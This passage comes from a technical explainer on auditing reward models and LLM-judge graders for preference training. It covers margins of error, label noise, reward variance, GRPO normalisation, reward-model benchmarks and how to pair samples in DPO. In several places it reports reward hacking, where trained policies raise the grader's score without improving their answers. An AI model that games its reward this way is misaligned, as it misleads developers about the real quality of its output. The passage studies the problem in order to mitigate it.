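Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the margin of error has to be calculated by treating each prompt and its answers as one unit. Landesberg uses a *bootstrap*, which draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps each prompt's answers together, and recalculates the statistic. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval.

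A rough formula for the standard error of the correlation, with m prompts and k answers to each, is

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{m(k-1)}}$$

The formula has k − 1 rather than k because subtracting the average removes one degree of freedom per prompt. With 200 prompts, four answers each and a correlation of 0.27, the standard error is 0.93/√600, or about 0.04.

On real data, the standard error can be larger than the formula predicts. In the main benchmark, the interval for the within-prompt correlation ran from 0.234 to 0.297, which implies a standard error of 0.016, while the formula gives 0.008 for 5,000 prompts. This is probably because prompts with unusually large differences between answers dominate the correlation, making the effective sample smaller than the number of prompts. If the error exceeds the formula by the same factor in a sample of 200 prompts, it would be 0.08,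 and a measured correlation of 0.42 could reflect a true value anywhere from 0.26 to 0.58. Reducing the standard error to 0.04 would take about 800 prompts, or 3,200 labelled answers. An audit of 200 prompts can still identify a very weak grader, but it may not distinguish a mediocre one from a good one.

Spreading the same number of labels over more prompts doesn't help, because it lowers m(k − 1), where m is the number of prompts and k is the number of answers to each. With 800 labels, m(k − 1) is 600 for 200 prompts with four answers each, 400 for 400 prompts with two, and 0 for 800 prompts with one, since a single answer has nothing to be compared with. Using 100 prompts with eight answers each raises it to 700, but then a few unusual prompts can sway the result.

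In Landesberg's simulation, favouring the prompts on which the grader was least sure, those with small gaps between the top two scores, gave a less precise estimate than choosing prompts at random. The variance was 20 percent higher when he labelled a quarter of the prompts, and twice as high when he labelled half. Random prompts worked well even when he labelled only a tenth of the 5,000. Estimated recovery was then 23.2 percent, with an interval of 17.3 to 29.1, against 21.0 percent for the full set.

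### When the reference labels are wrong too

An audit compares the grader with labels that also contain mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19 to 37 percent of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark are wrong. In *PLC-DPO*, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the labels on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, though some of those disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes.

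If label errors are independent of both quality and the grader's errors, they lower the observed correlation by a predictable amount. Let ρ be the share of within-prompt variance in the labels that reflects true quality. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

No grader can be expected to score above √ρ. The developer can estimate ρ by having two people label the same answers independently. If both are equally reliable, ρ is the correlation between their labels after subtracting prompt averages. If ρ is 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.42 between the grader and the labels suggests a true one of 0.42/√0.5, or about 0.59. Averaging the two people's labels raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.67 and the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.82.

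Pair accuracy shrinks in the same way as the DPO signal. If the reference is wrong on a share e of pairs, and its errors are unrelated to the grader's, then

$$P_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With e at 20 percent, a grader that orders 75 percent of pairs correctly appears to get only 65 percent right.

The corrections fail when the grader and the reference make the same mistakes. If both are language models biased toward the same style, they can agree with each other more than the grader agrees with the truth, and the correction would inflate the measured agreement further. At least part of the reference should therefore come from people or from tasks with verifiable answers.

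### A small training run

An audit can't predict the result of training, because the result also depends on the loss, β, the learning rate and the kinds of errors the grader makes. A trial on a few thousand prompts, with the settings planned for the full run, can provide that prediction with a modest amount of compute.

The trial needs a comparison besides the starting model. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues described earlier, training on reversed preferences also raised the mathematics score, so an improvement alone doesn't prove the labels were good. A second policy trained on the same pairs with random labels shows how much of the gain comes from training in general. If reference labels exist for enough pairs, a third policy trained on those labels shows how much the grader's errors reduce the gain.

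The grader under test should not also evaluate the trained policy, since it would reward any bias it had taught the policy. Human comparisons or tasks with known answers are safer, along with simple checks on answer length and refusals. Small differences need repeated runs. Luo and colleagues report win rates with standard deviations of up to 2.9 points across three random seeds, so a two-point gain in a single run could easily be chance.

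Adding errors to the labels on purpose can help a developer locate a weakness. If flipping another 10 percent of the labels at random barely changes the result, the grader's random mistakes are probably not what limits the policy. To test how sensitive the policy is to a bias, a developer can flip labels according to a feature of the answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) does this with length to create a preference for shorter answers. A policy that learns the added bias quickly would probably learn the grader's own biases just as quickly.

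## Is the right order enough?

The right order is enough for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores, and a grader can rank every answer correctly but score them so close together that the policy barely learns. Razin and colleagues proved this in March 2025. They also trained a small model with a grader that made no ranking mistakes, and it did worse than when they used graders that ranked more than a third of pairs incorrectly.

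### Reward variance

In the ice example, the grader gave the four answers 9, 6, 4 and 2. Suppose another reward model gives them 9.1, 9.0, 8.9 and 8.8, because it gives low scores only to gibberish and insults, which this policy never writes. Both graders rank the answers in the same order, but the second gives them nearly equal scores.

*Reward variance* measures this separation. It is the average squared distance of an answer's score from the prompt's average, over the answers that the policy tends to give:

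$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[e(x,y)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here e(x,y) is again the answer-level part of the score, and y and y′ are two independent samples from the policy. If the four answers are equally likely, the variance is 6.7 for the first grader and 0.0125 for the second.

Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold without making the grader any better at telling good samples from bad ones, so comparing variances makes sense only between graders on the same scale. Reward variance also depends on the policy. The second grader would give widely spread scores to a weak policy that does write gibberish.

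### Why small gaps slow training down

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number for each possible answer and converts these numbers into probabilities. If training follows the gradient of the average score, the number for answer *y* changes at the rate

$$\pi(y \mid x)\, e(x,y)$$

so when every score is close to the average, every change is small. Squaring these rates and adding them up gives

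$$\|\nabla\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2\, e(x,y)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, e(x,y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

because the square of a probability is never larger than the probability itself. The length of the gradient is therefore at most the standard deviation of the scores.

A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it could grow quickly once training got going. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small, and these control how fast the gradient can change. The policy therefore stays close to its starting point for a long time. For an ordinary language model, the time T needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

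$$T \;\ge\; C \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The average is over the training prompts, using the policy before training. C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The bound applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the grader's scores.

Because of the cube root, cutting the variance to an eighth only doubles the minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. Real training may take much longer than this minimum. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but developers estimate gradients from samples.

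A second theorem, for the simplified policy, shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfect grader and fast with one that puts almost every pair in the wrong order. Training is fast with the bad grader because it scores one good answer far above all the others. The policy moves straight to that answer, and the order of the rest hardly matters. No developer would build such a grader, but the example shows that the share of correctly ordered pairs may be a poor guide to training speed.

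### A perfect grader that taught slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues started with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model that they had fine-tuned on example answers. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five other reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from Pythia rather than from the models in UltraFeedback. For a sixth grader, they compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then used RLOO to train Pythia on UltraFeedback prompts, separately with each of these six graders and with ArmoRM itself.

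| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
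| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed grader raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate graders did. Even the original ArmoRM, which defines the true reward here, raised it less than an imperfect grader did over the first couple of passes through the prompts.

After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and accuracy on the policy's own answers at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

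These correlations deserve caution because they come from only six graders. The five trained graders rank in the same order on variance as on accuracy on the policy's answers, so only the sixth, artificial grader separates the two. The experiment shows convincingly that low variance can make a perfectly accurate grader work poorly, but it is much weaker evidence that variance matters more than accuracy among graders a developer would realistically choose from.

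The early lead of the imperfect graders did not last either. With longer training, the true reward under them levelled off sooner, and in some cases it could fall. This is *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the grader's score in ways that don't improve the answers. Policies trained with more accurate graders also usually reached a given level of true reward with less movement away from the starting policy. So a bold but fairly inaccurate grader may work well for a short run but could be a bad choice for a long one.

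The last two columns of the table show that the grader trained without any pairs from the policy is the best of the five trained graders on UltraFeedback answers but the worst on the policy's own answers. A developer who ranked these graders on a benchmark of other models' answers would get almost the reverse of their order on the policy's answers. Graders with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

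Razin and colleagues then used each of four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

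The same group later studied which ranking mistakes matter. In the simplified policy, an answer gains in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so a common, adequate answer can gain faster than a rare, excellent one. Suppose the policy gives an excellent answer, with a reward of 1, one time in a hundred, and an adequate one, with a reward of 0.8, thirty times in a hundred. Everything else it writes has a reward of −1. The average is −0.44, and the adequate answer gains about 26 times as fast as the excellent one. Soon the policy writes almost nothing but the adequate answer, so the reward variance is close to zero and training stalls.

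Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer starts out rare enough. A grader that wrongly scored the adequate answer at −1 would avoid the delay, because only the excellent answer would then be above average. They also find that a wrong score does little harm if it is still below the policy's average, since training makes that answer less likely anyway, or if the policy almost never gives that answer.

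Partial credit is a practical example of this trap. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried two formatting constraints. One version gave an answer 0.5 for each constraint it met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with all-or-nothing scoring. In some other cases of unequal difficulty, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing scoring failed, so neither is a safe default.

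Developers still need to worry about ranking errors. An error helps only when it affects certain answers, and nobody can target those without already knowing which answers are mediocre.

### Which methods use the gaps

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate grader is always optimal for best-of-n. Once the developer has selected a pair of responses, plain DPO also doesn't use the size of the gap between their scores.

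The gaps still affect DPO before that point. LLM-jp-4's minimum gap of two points would exclude every pair from the second grader's scores for the ice prompt, which span only 0.3 points. Grading noise can also reverse small gaps. If repeated gradings of the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, a single grading of each answer puts two answers that are truly 0.3 points apart in the wrong order 14 percent of the time, and two that are 0.1 apart 36 percent of the time. It practically never reverses a true gap of seven points.

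Reward models learn small gaps less reliably too. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained a model to rank answers using comparisons based on one set of scores, and then using comparisons based on evenly spaced scores in the same order. Even spacing gave substantially more accurate rankings when data were scarce, but the advantage shrank as the data grew.

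RLOO uses the gaps in full, while GRPO rescales them by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

### What GRPO's division does to near-ties

GRPO's division appears to solve the problem of low reward variance, because it gives every prompt's scores the same spread. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of answers, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, both groups have advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

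*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training language models to make recommendations, shows that with G answers in a group and the usual sample standard deviation, the squared advantages always add up to G − 1, however close the scores are. If seven of eight answers tie and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the lead is a hundredth of a point or the whole scale. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the advantages show only which one scored higher. GRPO then gets one bit from the pair, as DPO does.

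This would be harmless if the grader were always right about tiny differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality *f* plus noise ε with variance τ². In a large group, the advantage is then approximately

$$A_i \approx \frac{(f_i - \bar f) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}}$$

The division scales quality and noise by the same factor, so the share of noise in a prompt's signal stays the same, but the prompt's weight relative to the others in the batch changes.

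For example, suppose the grader's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts. The true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second, where the answers are nearly tied. Noise then makes up 1 percent of the squared advantages on the first prompt and 80 percent on the second. If the advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, the near-tied prompt supplies only about 1 percent of the combined total, and noise makes up 2 percent. With the division, each prompt supplies half, and noise makes up about 40 percent.

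Experiments support this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports better performance without the division when rewards were noisy and took many values. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems marked right or wrong. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* found that the reward rose faster and peaked higher without the division. That result is less conclusive, because a higher reward does not necessarily mean a better answer, and the version without the division also multiplied the advantages by a fixed factor of 6.

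*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same failure in models that generate images. When a reward model gave the images in a group nearly identical scores, the division magnified the differences between the scores, and the image model was optimized for spurious differences until it was reward hacking. The paper calls the magnified differences an "illusory advantage".

The division is useful when the grader is reliable. If a program checks eight answers and finds one correct, the large advantage of 2.47 goes to a real and rare success. As *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes, the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. But when a noisy judge marks answers right or wrong, the single success on a hard prompt may be a marking error, and it gets the same advantage.

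A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the overall size of the updates steady. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that a prompt's influence is then proportional to its share of the batch's reward variance, so near-ties have little effect. However, the model also learns slowly from a prompt with small but real differences, as one would expect from Razin and colleagues' theorem.

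In DPO, a minimum gap in the pair selection does roughly the job that leaving out the division does in GRPO.

### Do ranking benchmarks predict training results?

Developers often choose a reward model from a public benchmark, which reports how often each reward model prefers the better answer. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, was an unreliable guide. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with each of several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models.

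Their replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 human preferences between answers from 20 models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions, and each prompt has 32 answers from a single model, which is much closer to what a grader scores in training. Frick and colleagues removed most prompts on which fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the answers were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, the best of 15 graders picked the correct one 69 percent of the time on average over five subjects, and most of the others scored between 59 and 64 percent. A baseline that judged by length scored 46 percent.

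In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested on a larger scale how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's success at picking answers. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly with four answers each, so guessing scores 25 percent. They scored 113 reward models on it, then had each one pick the best of 16 answers by another model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to each question in seven standard tests. The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87.

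Benchmark scores predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but every reward model with a benchmark score from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version, so a higher score within that range made almost no difference.

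Some reward models with top benchmark scores did far worse when they were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both descend from the same base model. A reward model trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse, but by less. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

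It is unclear how far this advice extends, because the PPO runs used only one starting policy and all the graders were reward models. Apertus 1.5 improved under DPO with judges from the unrelated Qwen family, so a strong chat model evidently doesn't need to share the policy's origin to be a useful grader. A shared origin may matter more for a small reward model, which has to recognise fine differences between one policy's answers.

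Shang and colleagues also found ranking accuracy to be a weak predictor of the true gain, using four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters and 13 reward models. They measured accuracy on prompts from the training set itself, and also tested a version that ignores a mistake if every wrongly preferred answer scores below the policy's average. This second version usually predicted the gain better, but no version had a correlation above 0.4 with it, and in some settings the correlation was negative. They again used a reward model as the ground truth, though the results were similar when a GPT model judged the trained policies.

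One possible reason for the poor predictions is that most benchmarks only test whether a grader can pick the best answer or the winner of a pair, whereas GRPO and RLOO use the scores of the whole group. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a grader can rank a full list. For each of 842 instructions, one model wrote eight answers, and on average seven remained after filtering. People, or a program where possible, checked each answer against every constraint in the instruction. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets all the same constraints and at least one more.

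The measure is Kendall's correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best grader, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609, or about 80 percent of pairs in the right order. People reached 0.755, or about 88 percent. Both worked from a checklist of the constraints. Without one, Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.513, and the best dedicated reward model reached only 0.133, or about 57 percent. That reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, tops the table in *RewardBench 2* with a score of 84.1. The two benchmarks differ in more than format. Wen and colleagues' instructions have more than five constraints on average, and some depend on earlier turns of a conversation. Still, the contrast shows that a high score on one benchmark guarantees little about performance on another. The graders also did worse on answers from stronger models, which tend to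 be better and more alike.

Wen and colleagues checked their benchmark against best-of-8 selection on 300 new instructions and found that it predicted the results significantly better than older benchmarks did. They did not train a policy, so it is still unknown whether a grader's accuracy at ranking whole lists predicts the results of reinforcement learning any better than its accuracy at picking winners.

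*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Both answers in each of its pairs are of high general quality, but only one suits the particular user. Scores on these pairs reportedly track both best-of-n and PPO results more closely than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences do. A benchmark may predict training results best when it closely resembles the training task. If so, an audit on the developer's own prompts and policy would be a better guide than any public ranking.

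Such an audit can also measure reward variance with almost no extra work, because the developer already has several scores per prompt and can compute their spread without reference labels. Grading some answers twice shows how much of that spread is noise. If the typical gap between answers is no larger than the difference between two gradings of the same answer, stretching the scores will not help, and the developer needs a better grader or more varied samples.

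## Which answers should be paired, and how many should be sampled?

Drawing more samples is the easiest way to widen the gap between a prompt's best and worst answers. It also gives the grader more chances to make a large mistake, and very high or very low scores are more likely than others to be mistakes. The usual rule of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest works well with a handful of samples but can do harm with hundreds, mostly because of the low-scoring answer it selects as the rejected one.

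### Why the top score is partly luck

Suppose five answers have true scores of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and the grader's errors are −1, 0, +3, −1 and −1. The grader gives them 7, 7, 9, 4 and 3. The errors average zero, but the answer with the +3 error gets the top score. If a developer pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, their graded scores differ by six points, but their true scores differ by only two.

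Errors of this kind don't make large samples harmful. In the bell-curve model used earlier, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.70, sampling more answers raises the quality of the top-scoring one, even though its score overestimates that quality by more. The top-scoring answer of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in score and 0.81 in quality, while the top-scoring answer of 200 is 2.75 above in score and 1.92 in quality.

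Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 20 percent of the policy's answers are good (a true score of 8), 79 percent are ordinary (5), and 1 percent are bad (2) but written in a way that leads the grader to give them a 10. The grader scores all the other answers correctly.

| Samples | Chance that they include a bad answer scored 10 | Average true score of the grader's favourite |
|---|---|---|
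| 1 | 1% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5% | 6.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.1 |
| 20 | 18% | 6.9 |
| 200 | 87% | 2.8 |

The first few extra samples mostly turn up good answers, and later ones mostly turn up the bad answer that fools the grader.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the ground truth, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and selected answers with the smaller ones. For best-of-n, the true score changed roughly as

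$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here d measures how far the selected answers differ from the policy's ordinary ones, α is the initial rate of gain, and β (unrelated to the β in DPO) reflects how quickly the grader's errors reduce that gain. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows slowly with the number of samples, from 0.90 with five to 1.43 with 20 and 2.07 with 200, the true score can fall slowly after the peak. If the peak came at 20 samples, five samples would give 86 percent of the maximum gain and 200 would give 80 percent. Training on the selected answers over several rounds can move the policy much further.

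### Eighty-four trained models

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of samples affects DPO. They trained two Llama 3 and two Mistral models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback prompts. The policy wrote up to 200 answers per prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins after a correction for answer length.

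Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.8 percent. Training it to prefer its highest-scoring answers over its lowest-scoring ones raised that figure to 45.2 percent with five samples, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. The other three models also did not improve steadily as the number of samples grew.

To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 200 scores for each prompt. They picked seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven answers make 21 possible pairs, so with four models they trained 84 policies.

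The best results usually came from choosing an answer two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting one two standard deviations below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18 percent this way, about 3 points more than with the usual rule and five samples. Pairs with small gaps did badly, with a result of 34.63 percent when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above. Even so, no pairing made a model worse than it was before the training.

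A check on the same model with 400 samples shows the pattern in more detail.

| Rejected answer | Win rate, highest score chosen | Win rate, two standard deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two above | 28.4% | |

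The rejected answer can score anywhere between the mean and two standard deviations below it with little effect on the results. Results are worse when the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one or scores almost as well as the chosen answer. Choosing the highest-scoring answer works about as well as choosing the one two standard deviations above the mean, so errors at the top of ArmoRM's scale don't seem to have been the main problem here.

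It is less clear why the lowest answer is such a poor choice. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the highest-against-lowest pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. Their mathematical argument doesn't explain the result, because it puts the grader's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the policy's log-ratios. One plausible explanation is that the worst of 400 answers is of a kind the policy almost never writes, perhaps garbled or cut short. Rejecting it would lower the loss quickly but teach the policy little.

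Their practical rule is to choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the answer two standard deviations below the mean. On a bell curve, the worst of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below, but the table suggests this is low enough. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. A second reward model gave similar results, with the gains levelling off.

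The gains over five samples are small and should be treated with caution. Xiao and colleagues got 45.2 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the usual rule and five samples, while the team whose training recipe they followed had reported 48.2. That 3-point difference between two runs of the same recipe is as large as the improvement from the new rule. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the judge in AlpacaEval 2 has no known answers to check against. If the judge shares some of ArmoRM's preferences, a policy can score better by learning them. The losses of 7 to 11 points from rejecting the lowest of 400 answers are more convincing because they come from the same setup and judge.

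Going from five samples per prompt to 200 also means generating and grading about 12 million answers instead of 300,000 for a prompt set of this size. For most developers, a few points on one benchmark would not justify that. LLM-jp-4 and Apertus 1.5 draw between four and twelve samples per prompt from the policy, and the lowest-scoring sample is on average 1.0 to 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one is therefore probably safe for them.

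### Why better chosen answers help

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, work out which answers gain probability in a single small step of DPO. For an answer y, let P_w(y) be the true chance that it beats the answers it meets in the training pairs, and let P_θ(y) be the chance implied by the policy's current log-ratios. If each answer's probability can move independently, then

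$$\pi(y \mid x)\ \text{rises if}\ P_w(y) > P_\theta(y), \quad \text{and falls if}\ P_w(y) < P_\theta(y)$$

Before training, the policy's implied chance that an answer wins a comparison is one half, so an answer that wins 80 percent of its comparisons gains probability and one that wins 30 percent loses it. As the policy learns, the implied chance approaches the true one and the updates shrink. Training does not directly change the probability of an answer that never appears in a pair. Excellent answers can therefore affect training only if they are sampled, which is a reason to draw more samples.

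Kim and colleagues compare random pairs with pairs in which one answer is the best of K samples, using a simplified model whose answers are single numbers. The best-of-K pairs speed up learning most when the policy is far from the ideal answer. When the policy is close to it, they can make the loss surface flatter than random pairs do, which tends to slow optimization. Extra samples would therefore help more early in training than late.

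They also tested the idea on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, replacing the chosen answers in UltraFeedback with the policy's own highest-scoring samples. The resulting policy won 52.7 percent of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. A second round, with samples from the improved policy, raised this to 58.6 percent. The theory assumes an error-free grader, so it explains the benefit of large samples but not their risks.

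### Hard prompts

A follow-up experiment suggests that hard prompts are not the ones that benefit most from extra samples, even though the policy may write no good answer to them in five attempts.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, scored ten answers from the policy to each prompt and counted prompts with lower average scores as harder. They trained one policy on the hardest quarter of the UltraFeedback prompts and three others on equally large random selections from the rest. Every run paired the highest-scoring of five answers with the lowest-scoring. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the three runs on easier prompts averaged.

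| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts still helped, but they helped the two weaker models less than easy prompts did. The difference almost disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most capable of the three.

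Tulu scored 34.4 percent with all prompts, 38.9 with only the easiest 30 percent, and 33.5 with a random 30 percent. The gain from keeping the easiest prompts is probably somewhat inflated, because Xiao and colleagues tried shares from 10 to 50 percent on the same benchmark and 30 did best. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the score rose only from 38.8 to 40.1.

Three attempts to make better use of the hard prompts failed: training on easy prompts before hard ones, taking the chosen answer from 20 samples instead of five, and taking it from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Poor chosen answers therefore don't seem to be the main reason the policy learns less from hard prompts. Xiao and colleagues think its own capacity is the limit.

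They measure difficulty by a(x), the prompt-level part of the score, so some "hard" prompts may simply be of a kind that this reward model scores low. However, GPT-4o put more than 85 percent of a sample of prompts in the same quarter of difficulty as a(x) did. The grader may also rank answers least reliably on hard prompts, which an audit could test. The Tulu model wrote answers about 40 percent longer after training on easier prompts, and the length correction may not completely remove this effect.

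These results give some support to LLM-jp-4's rule of dropping prompts whose best answer scores 6 or less, at least for weaker policies. A stronger policy may gain nothing from such a rule.

### Pairs that differ in very little

Two samples usually differ in wording, structure, length and content, and DPO doesn't separate the differences that made one answer better from the rest. In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed making the two answers as similar as possible. In Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), the policy writes an answer and a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, improves it with as few changes as it can. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. In the ice example, the reviser might replace the trapped air bubbles in answer C with the open lattice and leave the rest alone. This method doesn't need a grader to rank answers, but the developer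 has to trust that the reviser's changes are improvements.

They compared four sets of pairs for the same 32,000 prompts, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy. They also tried several losses, including one of their own, APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

Unlike DPO, APO-zero separately raises the chosen answer's log-ratio and lowers the rejected answer's. The table shows the gain in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, for the best of 18 checkpoints.

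| Chosen and rejected answers | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Revised answer over the policy's original (CLAIR) | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Better over worse of two policy samples, as judged by GPT-4-turbo | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Better over worse of two answers by other models | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| New answer by GPT-4-turbo over the policy's answer | −5.00 | −1.70 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both the first and last rows, so the large difference between them is good evidence that similarity between the two answers in a pair helps. But the benefit depended on the loss. With plain DPO, pairs of policy samples did much better than revisions. With APO-zero, revisions led policy samples, but by only 0.6 points on a later version of the benchmark. Pairs of policy samples also share 39 percent of their tokens on average, against 43 percent for revisions, so a developer can get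 most of the similarity by sampling from the policy, without a reviser.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

CLAIR's weak result with DPO may be related to a side effect of similar pairs. The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. If the chosen answer drops from 10 to 5 percent and the rejected one from 10 to 1 percent, the loss falls because the chosen answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one. But 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, which may be better or worse than both.

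In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell in one set of runs from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "No" and "Never". Displacement can also be harmless, as when training to prefer "Yes" to "No" mostly moved probability to other spellings of "yes".

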